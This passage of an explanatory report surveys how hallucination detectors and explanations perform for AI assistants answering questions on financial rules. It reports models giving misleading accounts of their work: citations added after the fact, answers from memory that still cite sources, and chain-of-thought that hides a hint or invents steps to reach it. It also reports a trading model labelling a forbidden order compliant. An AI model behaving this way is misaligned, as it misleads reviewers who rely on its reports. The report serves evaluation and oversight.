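| Reason | The claim is unconditional, but the competent authority can request a period of up to seven years |

Zhou and colleagues store similar fields for each claim, with separate reasons for the grounding verdict and the factual verdict. They also record the quoted evidence, its location, and whether it came from the system's trace, an outside source or a calculation. With separate reasons, the auditor of the September record could have seen at once that the check had confirmed only the match with the old policy.

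The reason may not be a faithful explanation of how the detector reached its verdict, but the officer can check it against the passage.

This format does not work for omissions, because there is no claim to put in the first row. The check needs a second list that shows each obligation in the sources and where the answer covers it. For the bad answer, the entry for the seven-year extension would cite Article 16(7) and read "no matching claim".

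## How do hallucination detectors work, and how accurate are they on financial text?

Few hallucination detectors show a reviewer which claim is suspect, which source passage it was checked against, and why it was flagged. Some mark suspect words in the answer, and many return only a score. Their published accuracy on financial documents ranges from barely better than guessing to above 95%, but the highest figures come from tests in which researchers planted the errors or let the detector see the correct answer. No test described here measures how well a detector catches mistakes that an AI assistant makes on its own when answering questions about a rulebook.

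### The main types

An entailment classifier is a natural language inference (NLI) model that estimates the probabilities that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Given the whole last subparagraph of Article 16(7), a good classifier should give "after that the firm may delete them" a high probability of contradiction. These models are small and need little computing power. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran one on a laptop chip for *FinReflectKG*. The classifier doesn't give reasons, but if it checks the passages one at a time, the software can show the reviewer which passage scored highest.

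Small classifiers can usually read only a limited amount of text at once. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) addresses this by splitting a long document, processing the parts and combining the results. The paper reports that this method was more accurate and much faster than detectors based on large language models, on a dataset its researchers built.

A span-level classifier takes the question, the passages and the answer as input. It estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported, and the software joins neighbouring high-scoring tokens into a highlighted phrase. In the bad answer about call recordings, it would ideally highlight "may delete them". The reviewer then knows which words to doubt, but usually not which provision to check them against. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) proposes a detector that also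 links the answer to evidence in the source.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess the answer. Kumar and colleagues gave theirs the source page, the question and the answer, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. A firm can also ask the judge to quote the relevant passage and explain its verdict, so this type of detector can give a reviewer the most information. It needs no training examples, but a large model must reread all the passages for each check.

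Fine-tuned judges are smaller language models that developers train on labelled answers. They cost less to run than a large prompted judge, but someone has to label the answers first. Some return only "pass" or "fail", while others also write an explanation because their training examples contained explanations.

Embedding methods compare the answer with each line of the source and return the highest similarity score. They need little compute and can show the closest line, but that line may not support the answer. For example, "the firm must keep the recording" and "the firm need not keep the recording" share almost all their words but contradict each other.

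Uncertainty methods start from the idea that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing. One common measure is semantic entropy. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

> H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. If seven out of ten answers give a retention period of five years and three give seven years, H is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If all ten repeat the bad answer, H is zero, because the model is consistently wrong. Other methods use the probabilities a model gives to each word, or its internal numbers. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate open model read the answer and uses that model's internal numbers, so a firm could apply it even if it rents the model that writes the answers.

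| Type | Output | Cost per answer | What it can show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Probabilities of support, contradiction and neither | Very low | The best-matching passage, if it checks them one by one |
| Span-level classifier | Marked words in the answer | Very low | Where the suspected error is, but rarely the source |
| Embedding similarity | One number | Very low | The most similar line, which may not support the answer |
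| Prompted judge | Score or label, with a reason on request | One call to a large model | A quoted passage and an explanation |
| Fine-tuned judge | Label, sometimes with a reason | One call to a smaller model | An explanation, if its training included them |
| Uncertainty method | One number | Often ten or more calls | No evidence |

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) concludes that no single approach works well in all circumstances. For example, trained detectors depend on good labels, and uncertainty methods often miss errors the model makes with confidence. Alansari and Luqman consider combining approaches the most promising direction.

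### RAGTruth as a reference point

Researchers often compare detectors on RAGTruth, a general test set from 2024. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as covering question answering, news summaries and texts written from structured data. People marked the hallucinations in answers that language models had written without being told to make mistakes. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the question-answering part contains 5,767 answers from six models. The share of answers with at least one hallucination ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

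Current scores on RAGTruth are moderate. The detector that reads a separate model's internal numbers reached an F1 of 0.717 and an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random grounded one, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.69 on sets of natural errors, including RAGTruth. They found that a simple prompted judge was competitive with more specialised methods. For comparison, about 29% of RAGTruth's question-answering examples contain a hallucination, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.45.

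RAGTruth also has faults that make these scores hard to interpret. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* reports that the original annotators missed many hallucinated phrases, so a detector can lose points for finding a real error. The annotators also marked only the answers and did not link them to the source text, so the benchmark cannot test whether a detector points to the right evidence, which a compliance officer would particularly want to know. The source texts for the questions are also short, at most about 2,800 characters.

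### Natural errors in company filings

FinReflectKG-HalluBench, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, tests detectors on a language model's own errors in a financial setting. The model wrote questions and answers from single pages of the 2024 annual reports of 57 large American companies. Nine AI researchers and engineers checked the answers, one person per answer, and judged 242 of the 755 to be hallucinated. Kumar and colleagues chose pages where an automated check had rejected at least one question or answer, so this share does not measure how often the model normally errs.

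The best detectors reached an F1 between 0.82 and 0.86 at identifying grounded answers. That is only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than a program that accepted every answer, which would score 0.81 because 68% of the answers were grounded.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative because it also depends on how many hallucinated answers the detector catches:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

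Here TP is the number of grounded answers the detector accepted, TN the hallucinated answers it flagged, FP the hallucinated answers it accepted, and FN the grounded answers it flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

| Detector | F1, text only | MCC, text only | MCC with extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B, prompted judge | 0.863 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
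| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Vectara, trained classifier | 0.848 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned judge | 0.831 | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| LettuceDetect, span-level classifier | 0.827 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, embedding similarity | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Stella, embedding similarity | 0.820 | 0.304 | 0.264 |
| DeBERTa-v3, entailment classifier | 0.809 | 0.177 | 0.117 |

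The entailment classifier accepted 98% of the answers and caught only 13 of the 242 hallucinations. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold using the same answers they used to score it.

In the last column, the detectors also received facts that software had extracted from the page, such as a company's capital expenditure for a given year. Some of these facts were wrong, most often because they belonged to a different period. Adding the facts corrected 20 of the Qwen judge's verdicts but made 93 correct ones wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that the judges tended to follow the structured facts when they conflicted with the text. If a compliance team gave its detector a table of retention periods alongside the rulebook, an error in that table could likewise make the detector less accurate.

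Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable results, given how the answers were labeled. Annotators could reject an answer because the extracted fact behind it was wrong, an error that a detector given only the text could not detect. They also rejected answers that left out a unit such as "million".

### PHANTOM and long filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test built from documents that companies and funds file with the SEC. Each question is about an excerpt of roughly 500 tokens. A language model wrote a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, and people checked a subset. Longer versions of the test add other text from filings around the excerpt, up to a total of 30,000 tokens, and place the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

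PHANTOM found that models without special training had severe difficulty with long documents, and that training open models on its examples helped. *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)* (Thrift, 2026), a post on an accounting software company's blog, gives more detailed results for the short excerpts. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest F1, at 0.916, but it had also written the test answers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was next at 0.882, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did only slightly better than guessing.

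Length alone can separate many of PHANTOM's grounded and hallucinated answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the grounded ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while half of the grounded answers had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of at least 28 words would therefore catch all the hallucinations and reach an F1 above 0.80 without reading a filing. A detector trained on these examples might learn a similar rule, which would be useless on an assistant that always writes long answers.

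Word overlap is a less reliable clue. Chen, Zhu and Wang measured how many of an answer's three-word sequences also appeared in the source. The median share was 34% for hallucinated answers and 55% for grounded ones. But the grounded answers were either near-copies of the source or loose paraphrases, and the paraphrases often overlapped with it less than the hallucinations did. A detector that relied on overlap would therefore wrongly flag many grounded answers that explain a rule in plain language.

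### Which errors a detector misses

PHANTOM classes 81% of its hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source, so a detector's overall score is a poor measure of how well it catches other kinds of error. Chen, Zhu and Wang therefore had a model write new hallucinations in nine categories, with about 454 attempts in each. A separate step checked whether each attempt had produced a real hallucination, and then a detector based on a language model assessed the answers.

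| Category | Attempts that produced a hallucination | Hallucinations the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-style | 66.3% | 46.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 87.2% | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 100.0% | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 99.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Wrong time or period | 97.1% | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 88.1% | 6.8% |
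| Regulatory | 99.6% | 5.3% |

The detector was 80.2% accurate overall at deciding whether an answer was hallucinated, but only 44.7% accurate at naming the category of hallucination. It never correctly assigned two of the nine categories, instruction drift and reasoning hallucination, probably because its prompt did not list them as options. A reviewer who relied on its labels would often have looked for the wrong kind of mistake.

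In most categories, the detector was more likely to miss a hallucination the more it differed from the correct answer or the source. Document length made no measurable difference, and the detector missed between 19% and 24% of hallucinations at every length. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' finding that hallucinations are harder to detect in long documents. The two studies used different hallucinations, and Chen, Zhu and Wang analysed only one detector, so a firm should run its own test with as many passages as its assistant normally uses.

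#### Did the test contain grounded answers?

This test contained 3,654 verified hallucinations and 431 answers that the model had failed to falsify. The researchers did not write any grounded answers for it. Flagging every answer as a hallucination would have been 89% accurate, compared with 80.2% for the detector.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the same program would also have wrongly flagged all 431 grounded answers. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged only about a dozen of them, or 3%, and missed about 22% of the hallucinations. But the 431 are not typical grounded answers, because more than a third come from failed attempts to produce PHANTOM-style errors. Only two come from failed attempts to produce regulatory errors, so the test provides almost no evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag a correct statement about a rule.

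#### The improved detector

Chen, Zhu and Wang then rewrote the prompt so that the detector decides whether an answer is hallucinated before choosing a category. Accuracy rose to 95.6% for the first decision and 56.1% for the category. However, the new prompt has the detector compare the answer with the question, the source and the correct answer, which a deployed detector does not have.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) tested models on altered financial text and found that they detected the changes much better when they could compare the altered version with the original. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the two-stage design, because its developers created it after studying the first detector's mistakes on the same examples. The 95.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well this detector would perform at a firm.

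#### Regulatory errors

The detector missed 24 of 452 regulatory hallucinations (5.3%), the lowest miss rate of any category. But the paper's comparison of the two detectors gives the original detector an accuracy of 89.7% on the same category, which would mean about twice as many errors. The two figures are inconsistent, so 5.3% is best read as the more favourable of two estimates.

Either way, the result applies to answers about company filings. The study gives an invented regulatory requirement as an example of a harmful error, which may stand out in a passage about a company's finances. The bad answer about call recordings instead includes a permission that the source does not grant. Of the study's categories, this error most resembles an unsupported inference, and the detector missed 26.4% of those.

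### ECLIPSE and its 92%

Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, describes an uncertainty method called ECLIPSE that also measures whether the evidence affects the answer. The system asks the model the same question ten times to estimate semantic entropy. It then calculates how likely the model considers the answer with and without the evidence:

> ΔL = log p(answer | question, evidence) − log p(answer | question)

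A large positive ΔL means that the evidence made the answer much more likely. A value near zero suggests that the model would have given the same answer without the documents, which is a warning sign in a RAG assistant. A statistical model combines ΔL, the entropy and five related measurements into one probability of hallucination. Each check takes 12 calls to the language model and costs about one US cent with GPT-3.5-turbo, the older model that Singha used.

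Singha tested ECLIPSE on 100 financial questions, each with one grounded answer and one made wrong by changing a number, swapping a name, reversing a statement or adding an invented fact. On these 200 answers, ECLIPSE had an AUC of 0.89, against 0.50 for semantic entropy alone.

The 92% reduction in hallucination rate in the paper's title applies only when ECLIPSE accepts the 30% of answers ranked safest. Of those answers, 3.3% were hallucinated, compared with 43.3% when semantic entropy alone was used to choose the answers. When ECLIPSE accepted 90% of the answers, 44.4% of the accepted answers were hallucinated, compared with half of the full set.

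The semantic entropy baseline also seems bound to fail. Semantic entropy depends on the question and the evidence, which were the same for both answers in a pair, so it could not tell them apart. The 92% is therefore an improvement over effectively random selection.

A more serious problem is that the wrong answers were deliberate edits rather than mistakes by GPT-3.5-turbo. A model is likely to assign a low probability to an edited number, but it may assign a high probability to an error it makes itself. Singha presents the work as a small controlled study and acknowledges that the test contains few if any natural hallucinations. He adds that the score may be inflated because one of the measurements penalises contradictions, which the test creates on purpose.

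ECLIPSE also needs the probability of each word, which some providers do not supply. When Singha replaced these probabilities with rough estimates for Claude-3-Haiku, the AUC fell to 0.59, although the change of model may explain part of the drop.

### Conversations about Korean finance

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, is the benchmark closest to the work of a compliance assistant. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate conversations of four to eight questions and answers. About 72% of the source documents came from Korea's financial supervisor and the rest from its consumer agency. Two models then planted errors by changing a few words, replacing the relevant passages with similar but useless ones, or replacing a good answer with a refusal. Human annotators reviewed and corrected the test examples, half of which contained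 hallucinations.

The table shows how several models performed as prompted judges. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 88% |

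Llama-3.1-8B has the best recall only because it flags nearly everything. GPT-4o and GPT-5 catch almost the same share of errors, but GPT-4o raises three times as many false alarms. Newer models may do better.

The judges were especially poor at recognising when an assistant was right not to answer. When the passages did not contain the answer and the assistant said so, GPT-5 recognised the refusal as justified in only 35% of cases. A compliance assistant should often say that the documents do not settle a question, and such a judge would flag many of those replies as errors.

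Among three Qwen models, the larger ones missed fewer altered numbers and fewer changes to words such as "only" or "minimum", but they were hardly better at noticing when one financial term had replaced another, such as "credit loan" for "mortgage loan". Rulebooks use many defined terms, so this weakness could matter more there than in company accounts.

#### Training a smaller judge

Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,624 example conversations, which took about four hours on eight graphics processors. In a harder version of the test, where the model also had to judge whether each refusal was justified, training raised the share of hallucinations it identified from 44.6% to 86.4%. GPT-5 identified 81.0%.

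Including reasons in the training examples raised overall accuracy from 82.2% to 89.6%. Each reason stated whether the passages contained the answer, quoted the relevant text if they did, and then gave the verdict.

This is encouraging for firms that cannot send confidential questions to an outside provider. However, the training and test examples came from the same process. GPT-4o inserted all the errors in the training set and about half of those in the test set, so the small judge may partly have learned how GPT-4o writes errors. The training and test documents came from different institutions, which makes it less likely that the judge memorized the content.

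### Planted errors and real ones

Most of these tests use planted errors because natural ones are expensive to find and label, but planted errors can be much easier to detect. The trained detector from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on natural errors but reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a test whose errors a model wrote on request. The detector based on internal numbers had an AUC of almost 1.0 on HaluEval and 0.83 on RAGTruth.

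One reason is that a model writes differently when told to hallucinate than when it makes a mistake unprompted. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that HaluEval's errors were separate from its correct answers, while natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers. The labels can also be wrong. A model may fail to produce the requested error, as happened 431 times in the study of PHANTOM, and a supposedly correct answer may contain an error nobody planted.

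How hard the planted errors are to detect also depends on which model wrote them. In K-FinHallu, GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's answers tended to be off topic, while Gemini's used nearby information that answered a different question. For a question about when monitoring of preparations for a new rule on money market funds would begin, Gemini's answer gave the date the rule took effect. A compliance assistant could easily make this mistake, because many rules have several dates.

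Cho and colleagues also examined a chatbot in use at a financial firm. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers for some kind of error. Experts inspected 434 of these and found 224 hallucinations, from which the researchers estimate that about 22% of all the answers were hallucinated. The mix of errors was quite different from the benchmark's:

| Error | Share of errors in K-FinHallu | Share of errors in the deployed chatbot |
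|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passages or conversation | 39% | 20% |
| Adds something the passages do not support | 19% | 37% |
| Answers a different question | 19% | 9% |
| Refuses although the passages contain the answer | 13% | 5% |
| Answers although the passages do not contain the answer | 10% | 29% |

Two-thirds of the chatbot's hallucinations came from adding unsupported material or answering without evidence, compared with 29% of those in the benchmark. GPT-5 detected 77% of the unsupported additions that GPT-4o had deliberately inserted and 62% of those that Gemini had inserted. For answers given without evidence, the rates were 90% and 74%. A firm that knows which errors its own assistant makes can learn more from these separate rates than from the overall score.

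Only one of the chatbot's 224 hallucinations was a changed qualifier such as "only" or "within". Such errors may be rare, or the human assessors may have missed them, since a missing "only" is hard to spot in an otherwise correct sentence.

### Rulebooks and company filings

FinReflectKG-HalluBench, PHANTOM and most of ECLIPSE's examples draw on company or fund filings. FinGround, described earlier, was also built for filings. K-FinHallu is closer to a compliance department's needs, but the supervisor's documents it includes are not necessarily rules. For example, Cho and colleagues show one that sets out the Korean supervisor's plans for consumer protection.

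Tests of hallucination detectors can be simpler for filings than for regulations. In FinReflectKG-HalluBench, each answer comes from a single page and requires no calculation, so a detector can check the answer against that page alone. An answer about a regulation may depend on a definition or exception in another chapter, which the detector's input may not include.

*FAITH* (2025) measures how often models hallucinate about tables in annual reports, but does not test detectors. It hides a figure in a report and asks the model to fill it in. The rest of the report often determines the hidden figure, so researchers get natural errors with known correct answers and don't need human labels. This also makes tests easier to build from filings than they would be from legislation, since nobody can work out a hidden retention period from the rest of a directive.

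In the existing results, detectors caught wrong numbers and invented regulatory requirements fairly well, but they often missed unsupported inferences and mix-ups between related terms. The errors they missed are probably more dangerous in a compliance assistant, because an unsupported permission or the wrong legal term can look correct and change what the firm does.

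## Do the system's explanations help a reviewer catch its errors?

Detectors miss some errors, so a human reviewer has to find the rest. She can work from the answer's citations and sometimes from reasoning the model wrote before answering. Either may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model produced the answer. Even a faithful explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong answer so convincing that she stops checking.

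### Citations added after the fact

A language model may write an answer such as "five years" from memory, then look for a passage to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document and that document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The causal effect is hard to test because the answer and citation look the same whether or not the document had one.

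The researchers tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer onto the end of another passage and asked the question again. A phrase without context adds no evidence, so it should not change the citations. However, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was a random document.

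*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test and also counted how often a model cites the same passage without the planted words. This never happened with relevant but uncited passages, so the planted words caused every change counted there. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model moved its citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 3% on web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead.

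Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead just be following instructions, since it was told to answer only from the passages and the altered passage does contain the words of the answer. Either way, wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage. When answering from a rulebook, a model could therefore write a correct sentence about brokers but cite a similarly worded chapter on fund managers.

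The researchers also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. Evidence that a vendor's model has become more accurate therefore does not show that its citations have improved.

### Answers that ignore the passages

A more direct test is to change a fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number in every retrieved passage with a false one and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it gave the false value and answered from memory if it repeated the original one.

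Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from the model's memory. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same share as for other claims, so a citation doesn't indicate that the model used the source.

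The models also answered from memory more often when the false value was less plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases and a larger one in 8.5%. When they moved dates by more than a century, these shares rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The smaller model answered from memory in 13% of cases where it could give the value without any passages, compared with 3% where it could not. This suggests that the risk is higher for well-known laws than for internal policies that the model has never seen.

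In about a quarter of cases, the larger model gave a more useful answer, reporting the false value alongside the one it had learned in training and warning that the source seemed wrong. A similar warning in September could have alerted the archive administrator that the firm's policy omitted the seven-year extension in the directive.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers could not distinguish remembered claims from the rest. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so any check for support will pass. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it does not explain this result, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from the passages. For one model, none of the 35 passages cited for remembered claims contained the claimed value. Simply comparing numbers would have caught all 35, so the classifiers' failure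 reflects their own weakness more than the limits of checking.

A model's answers from memory are most dangerous to a compliance officer after a rule changes, because the model may give the period from the old rule and cite the new text. She will see the mismatch if she opens the citation. The evidence does not cover the largest commercial models, which do not provide the probabilities the researchers needed for part of their analysis.

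### Reasoning written out by the model

Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for treating these steps as a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the conclusion, and the conclusion must depend on the steps. The steps must also include every critical cause of the conclusion and follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or legal constraints.

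To test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to the question that suggests an answer. If the model adopts the hint, its reasoning should mention it. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another example, a model given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" worked backwards from 4 and invented arithmetic to reach it.

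Compliance staff can give such hints without meaning to. An administrator might ask, "We can delete the recordings after five years, right?" The assistant could agree because of how she phrased the question and then present its conclusion as a reading of Article 16(7).

These figures describe models that vendors have since replaced, and hint tests can overstate the problem. Results also depend on the grading method and on which text researchers examine. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated grader judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while another judged 82.6% faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, across twelve open-weight models, the hidden reasoning contained words acknowledging the hint in 87.5% of cases, compared with 28.6% for the answers shown to users. If the vendor supplies the hidden reasoning, a firm has a good reason to store it in the answer record.

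Models also differ in how they depart from a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of three large models working from sources that the paper classes as opposing. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then overrode it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. The paper treats open argument as more dangerous because it looks responsible. But a reviewer who knows that the assistant must follow the source can spot an open argument in the reasoning, but not a silent departure.

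Faithful reasoning is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because a model can accurately describe how it misread an exception. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness across its datasets and models.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it predicts how editing the prompt changes the model's answer. In one example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. An AI agent investigating the error suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were the cause. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

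A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one to two dollars in model fees. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal numbers, and none helped another AI system predict the effect of an edit. To find out why its assistant gave a particular answer, a firm seems better off rerunning the question with controlled changes than looking inside the model.

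### Counterfactual checks on money-laundering alerts

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* applies this idea to alerts about possible money laundering. Banks' monitoring systems produce many of these alerts, and analysts must decide whether to dismiss each one, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. In the paper's design, a language model recommends one of these outcomes and cites evidence such as transactions, customer details and internal policy.

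The system then runs two kinds of counterfactual check. A decision check looks for a small, plausible change to the facts that would alter the recommendation, such as removing a link to a high-risk counterparty. An evidence check removes a key item that the model cited and runs the model again. The model should stop citing the missing item and adjust its recommendation or reasons. If it gives the same reasons, they did not depend on the cited item.

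The researchers used two public sources of artificial data. SynthAML10 contains more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records, and AMLSim simulates laundering patterns. They report these scores out of 1:

| System | Found a valid change that alters the outcome | Reacted properly to the loss of key evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.28 | 0.39 |
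| With retrieval | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.58 | 0.76 |

With retrieval alone, 96% of the cited identifiers were valid, but many citations were still decorative. The checks improved the score for lost evidence by a third, but the remaining gap is large given that an investigator may copy the system's reasons into a case file.

Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, because the full system keeps only counterfactuals that pass checks similar to the ones used for scoring. A separate rules engine or scoring model also determines whether a change alters the outcome, and its logic may differ from the language model's. The paper does not name the language models or give margins of error. With the checks, the F1 score for escalation quality rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, which could be chance.

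The researchers also describe a test with irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, which should not affect the decision. They do not report its result, so a high score for reacting to lost evidence could come partly from a model whose decisions change easily.

### Testing the answer about call recordings

A firm can run similar checks on the question about call recordings. An engineer makes a separate copy of the assistant, so that no employee sees the altered text, and starts with the passages needed for the good answer. She then makes one change at a time:

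| Change | What should happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "five years" with "six years" as the basic period in every passage | The answer gives six years | It still gives five and cites Article 16(7) |
| Delete every reference to the seven-year extension | The answer drops the extension | It keeps the extension and its citation |
| Delete every passage that gives a retention period | The assistant replies that the documents do not settle the question | It gives five years anyway |
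| Reverse the order of the passages | The answer stays the same | The period or the citation changes |

The engineer should ask the question several times with each version, since answers can vary even when the text hasn't changed. She should also check headings and document titles for the true value. Abbas and colleagues initially changed only the body of each passage, which left the true value in some titles and roughly doubled their estimate of how often models answered from memory.

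The bad answer in September would have passed the test because it was faithful to an expired policy. If an engineer had changed "five years" to "six years" in that policy, the assistant would presumably have answered "six". If the engineer replaced version 3 with version 4, the answer should include the seven-year extension, which would show how the missing update had affected the original answer.

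These checks are therefore best suited to testing a system before use and investigating a doubtful answer. A reviewer with a queue of answers has no time to alter the passages behind each one, and she can usually check an answer faster by reading the current provision.

### When an auditor reads the trader's reasons

An explanation can also make an error harder to find. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which software applies fixed trading rules, so it is always clear whether an order is allowed. They asked four current models to audit 256 orders placed by an earlier DeepSeek model, half of which the software had rejected.

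In the first version, the auditors received the rules, the account's state and the order. The second version added the trading model's reasoning and compliance statement. The third added an explicit instruction to check the order, and a separate version showed the software's decision. For one order in the simulation, the trading model recorded a 15.4% price rise, well beyond the 10% daily limit, then submitted a sale and labelled it compliant with every rule.

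The table shows the share of forbidden orders that each auditor accepted:

| Auditor | Rules, account and order | With the trader's reasons | With reasons and a checking instruction | With reasons and the software's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

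The trader's reasons raised the number of orders Claude Fable wrongly accepted from 8 to 19 out of 128, and the checking instruction cut it to 2. Claude Fable rejected no permitted orders in any of these three versions, so it did not improve by rejecting everything. For the other three models, the effects of the reasons and of the checking instruction could not be clearly distinguished from chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted 14% of the forbidden orders even when it could see that the software had rejected them.

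The experiment added the reasoning and the compliance statement together, so it cannot show which of them misled Claude Fable. The rules were also much simpler than real legislation. Still, the result supports an easy precaution for firms that use a language model to check answers. They can have the model compare the answer with the source before it sees the assistant's reasoning, and they can list in its instructions the conditions, exceptions and dates it must check.

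### What people do with explanations

Experiments with people have found an effect similar to the one in ReguSim, where the auditors were language models and might not react as people do. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

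Sources may help a reviewer catch errors better than explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 participants. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but participants relied less on incorrect answers when those answers included sources.

Lawyers are trained to check sources, so explanations may mislead them less easily than studies of the general public suggest. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues found that law students who used a legal research tool with retrieval produced about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, produced more. The two tools differed in several ways, so the trial does not show that citations caused the difference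 in hallucinations.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests that explanations sometimes help because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze, and a larger reward for correct answers also reduced it.

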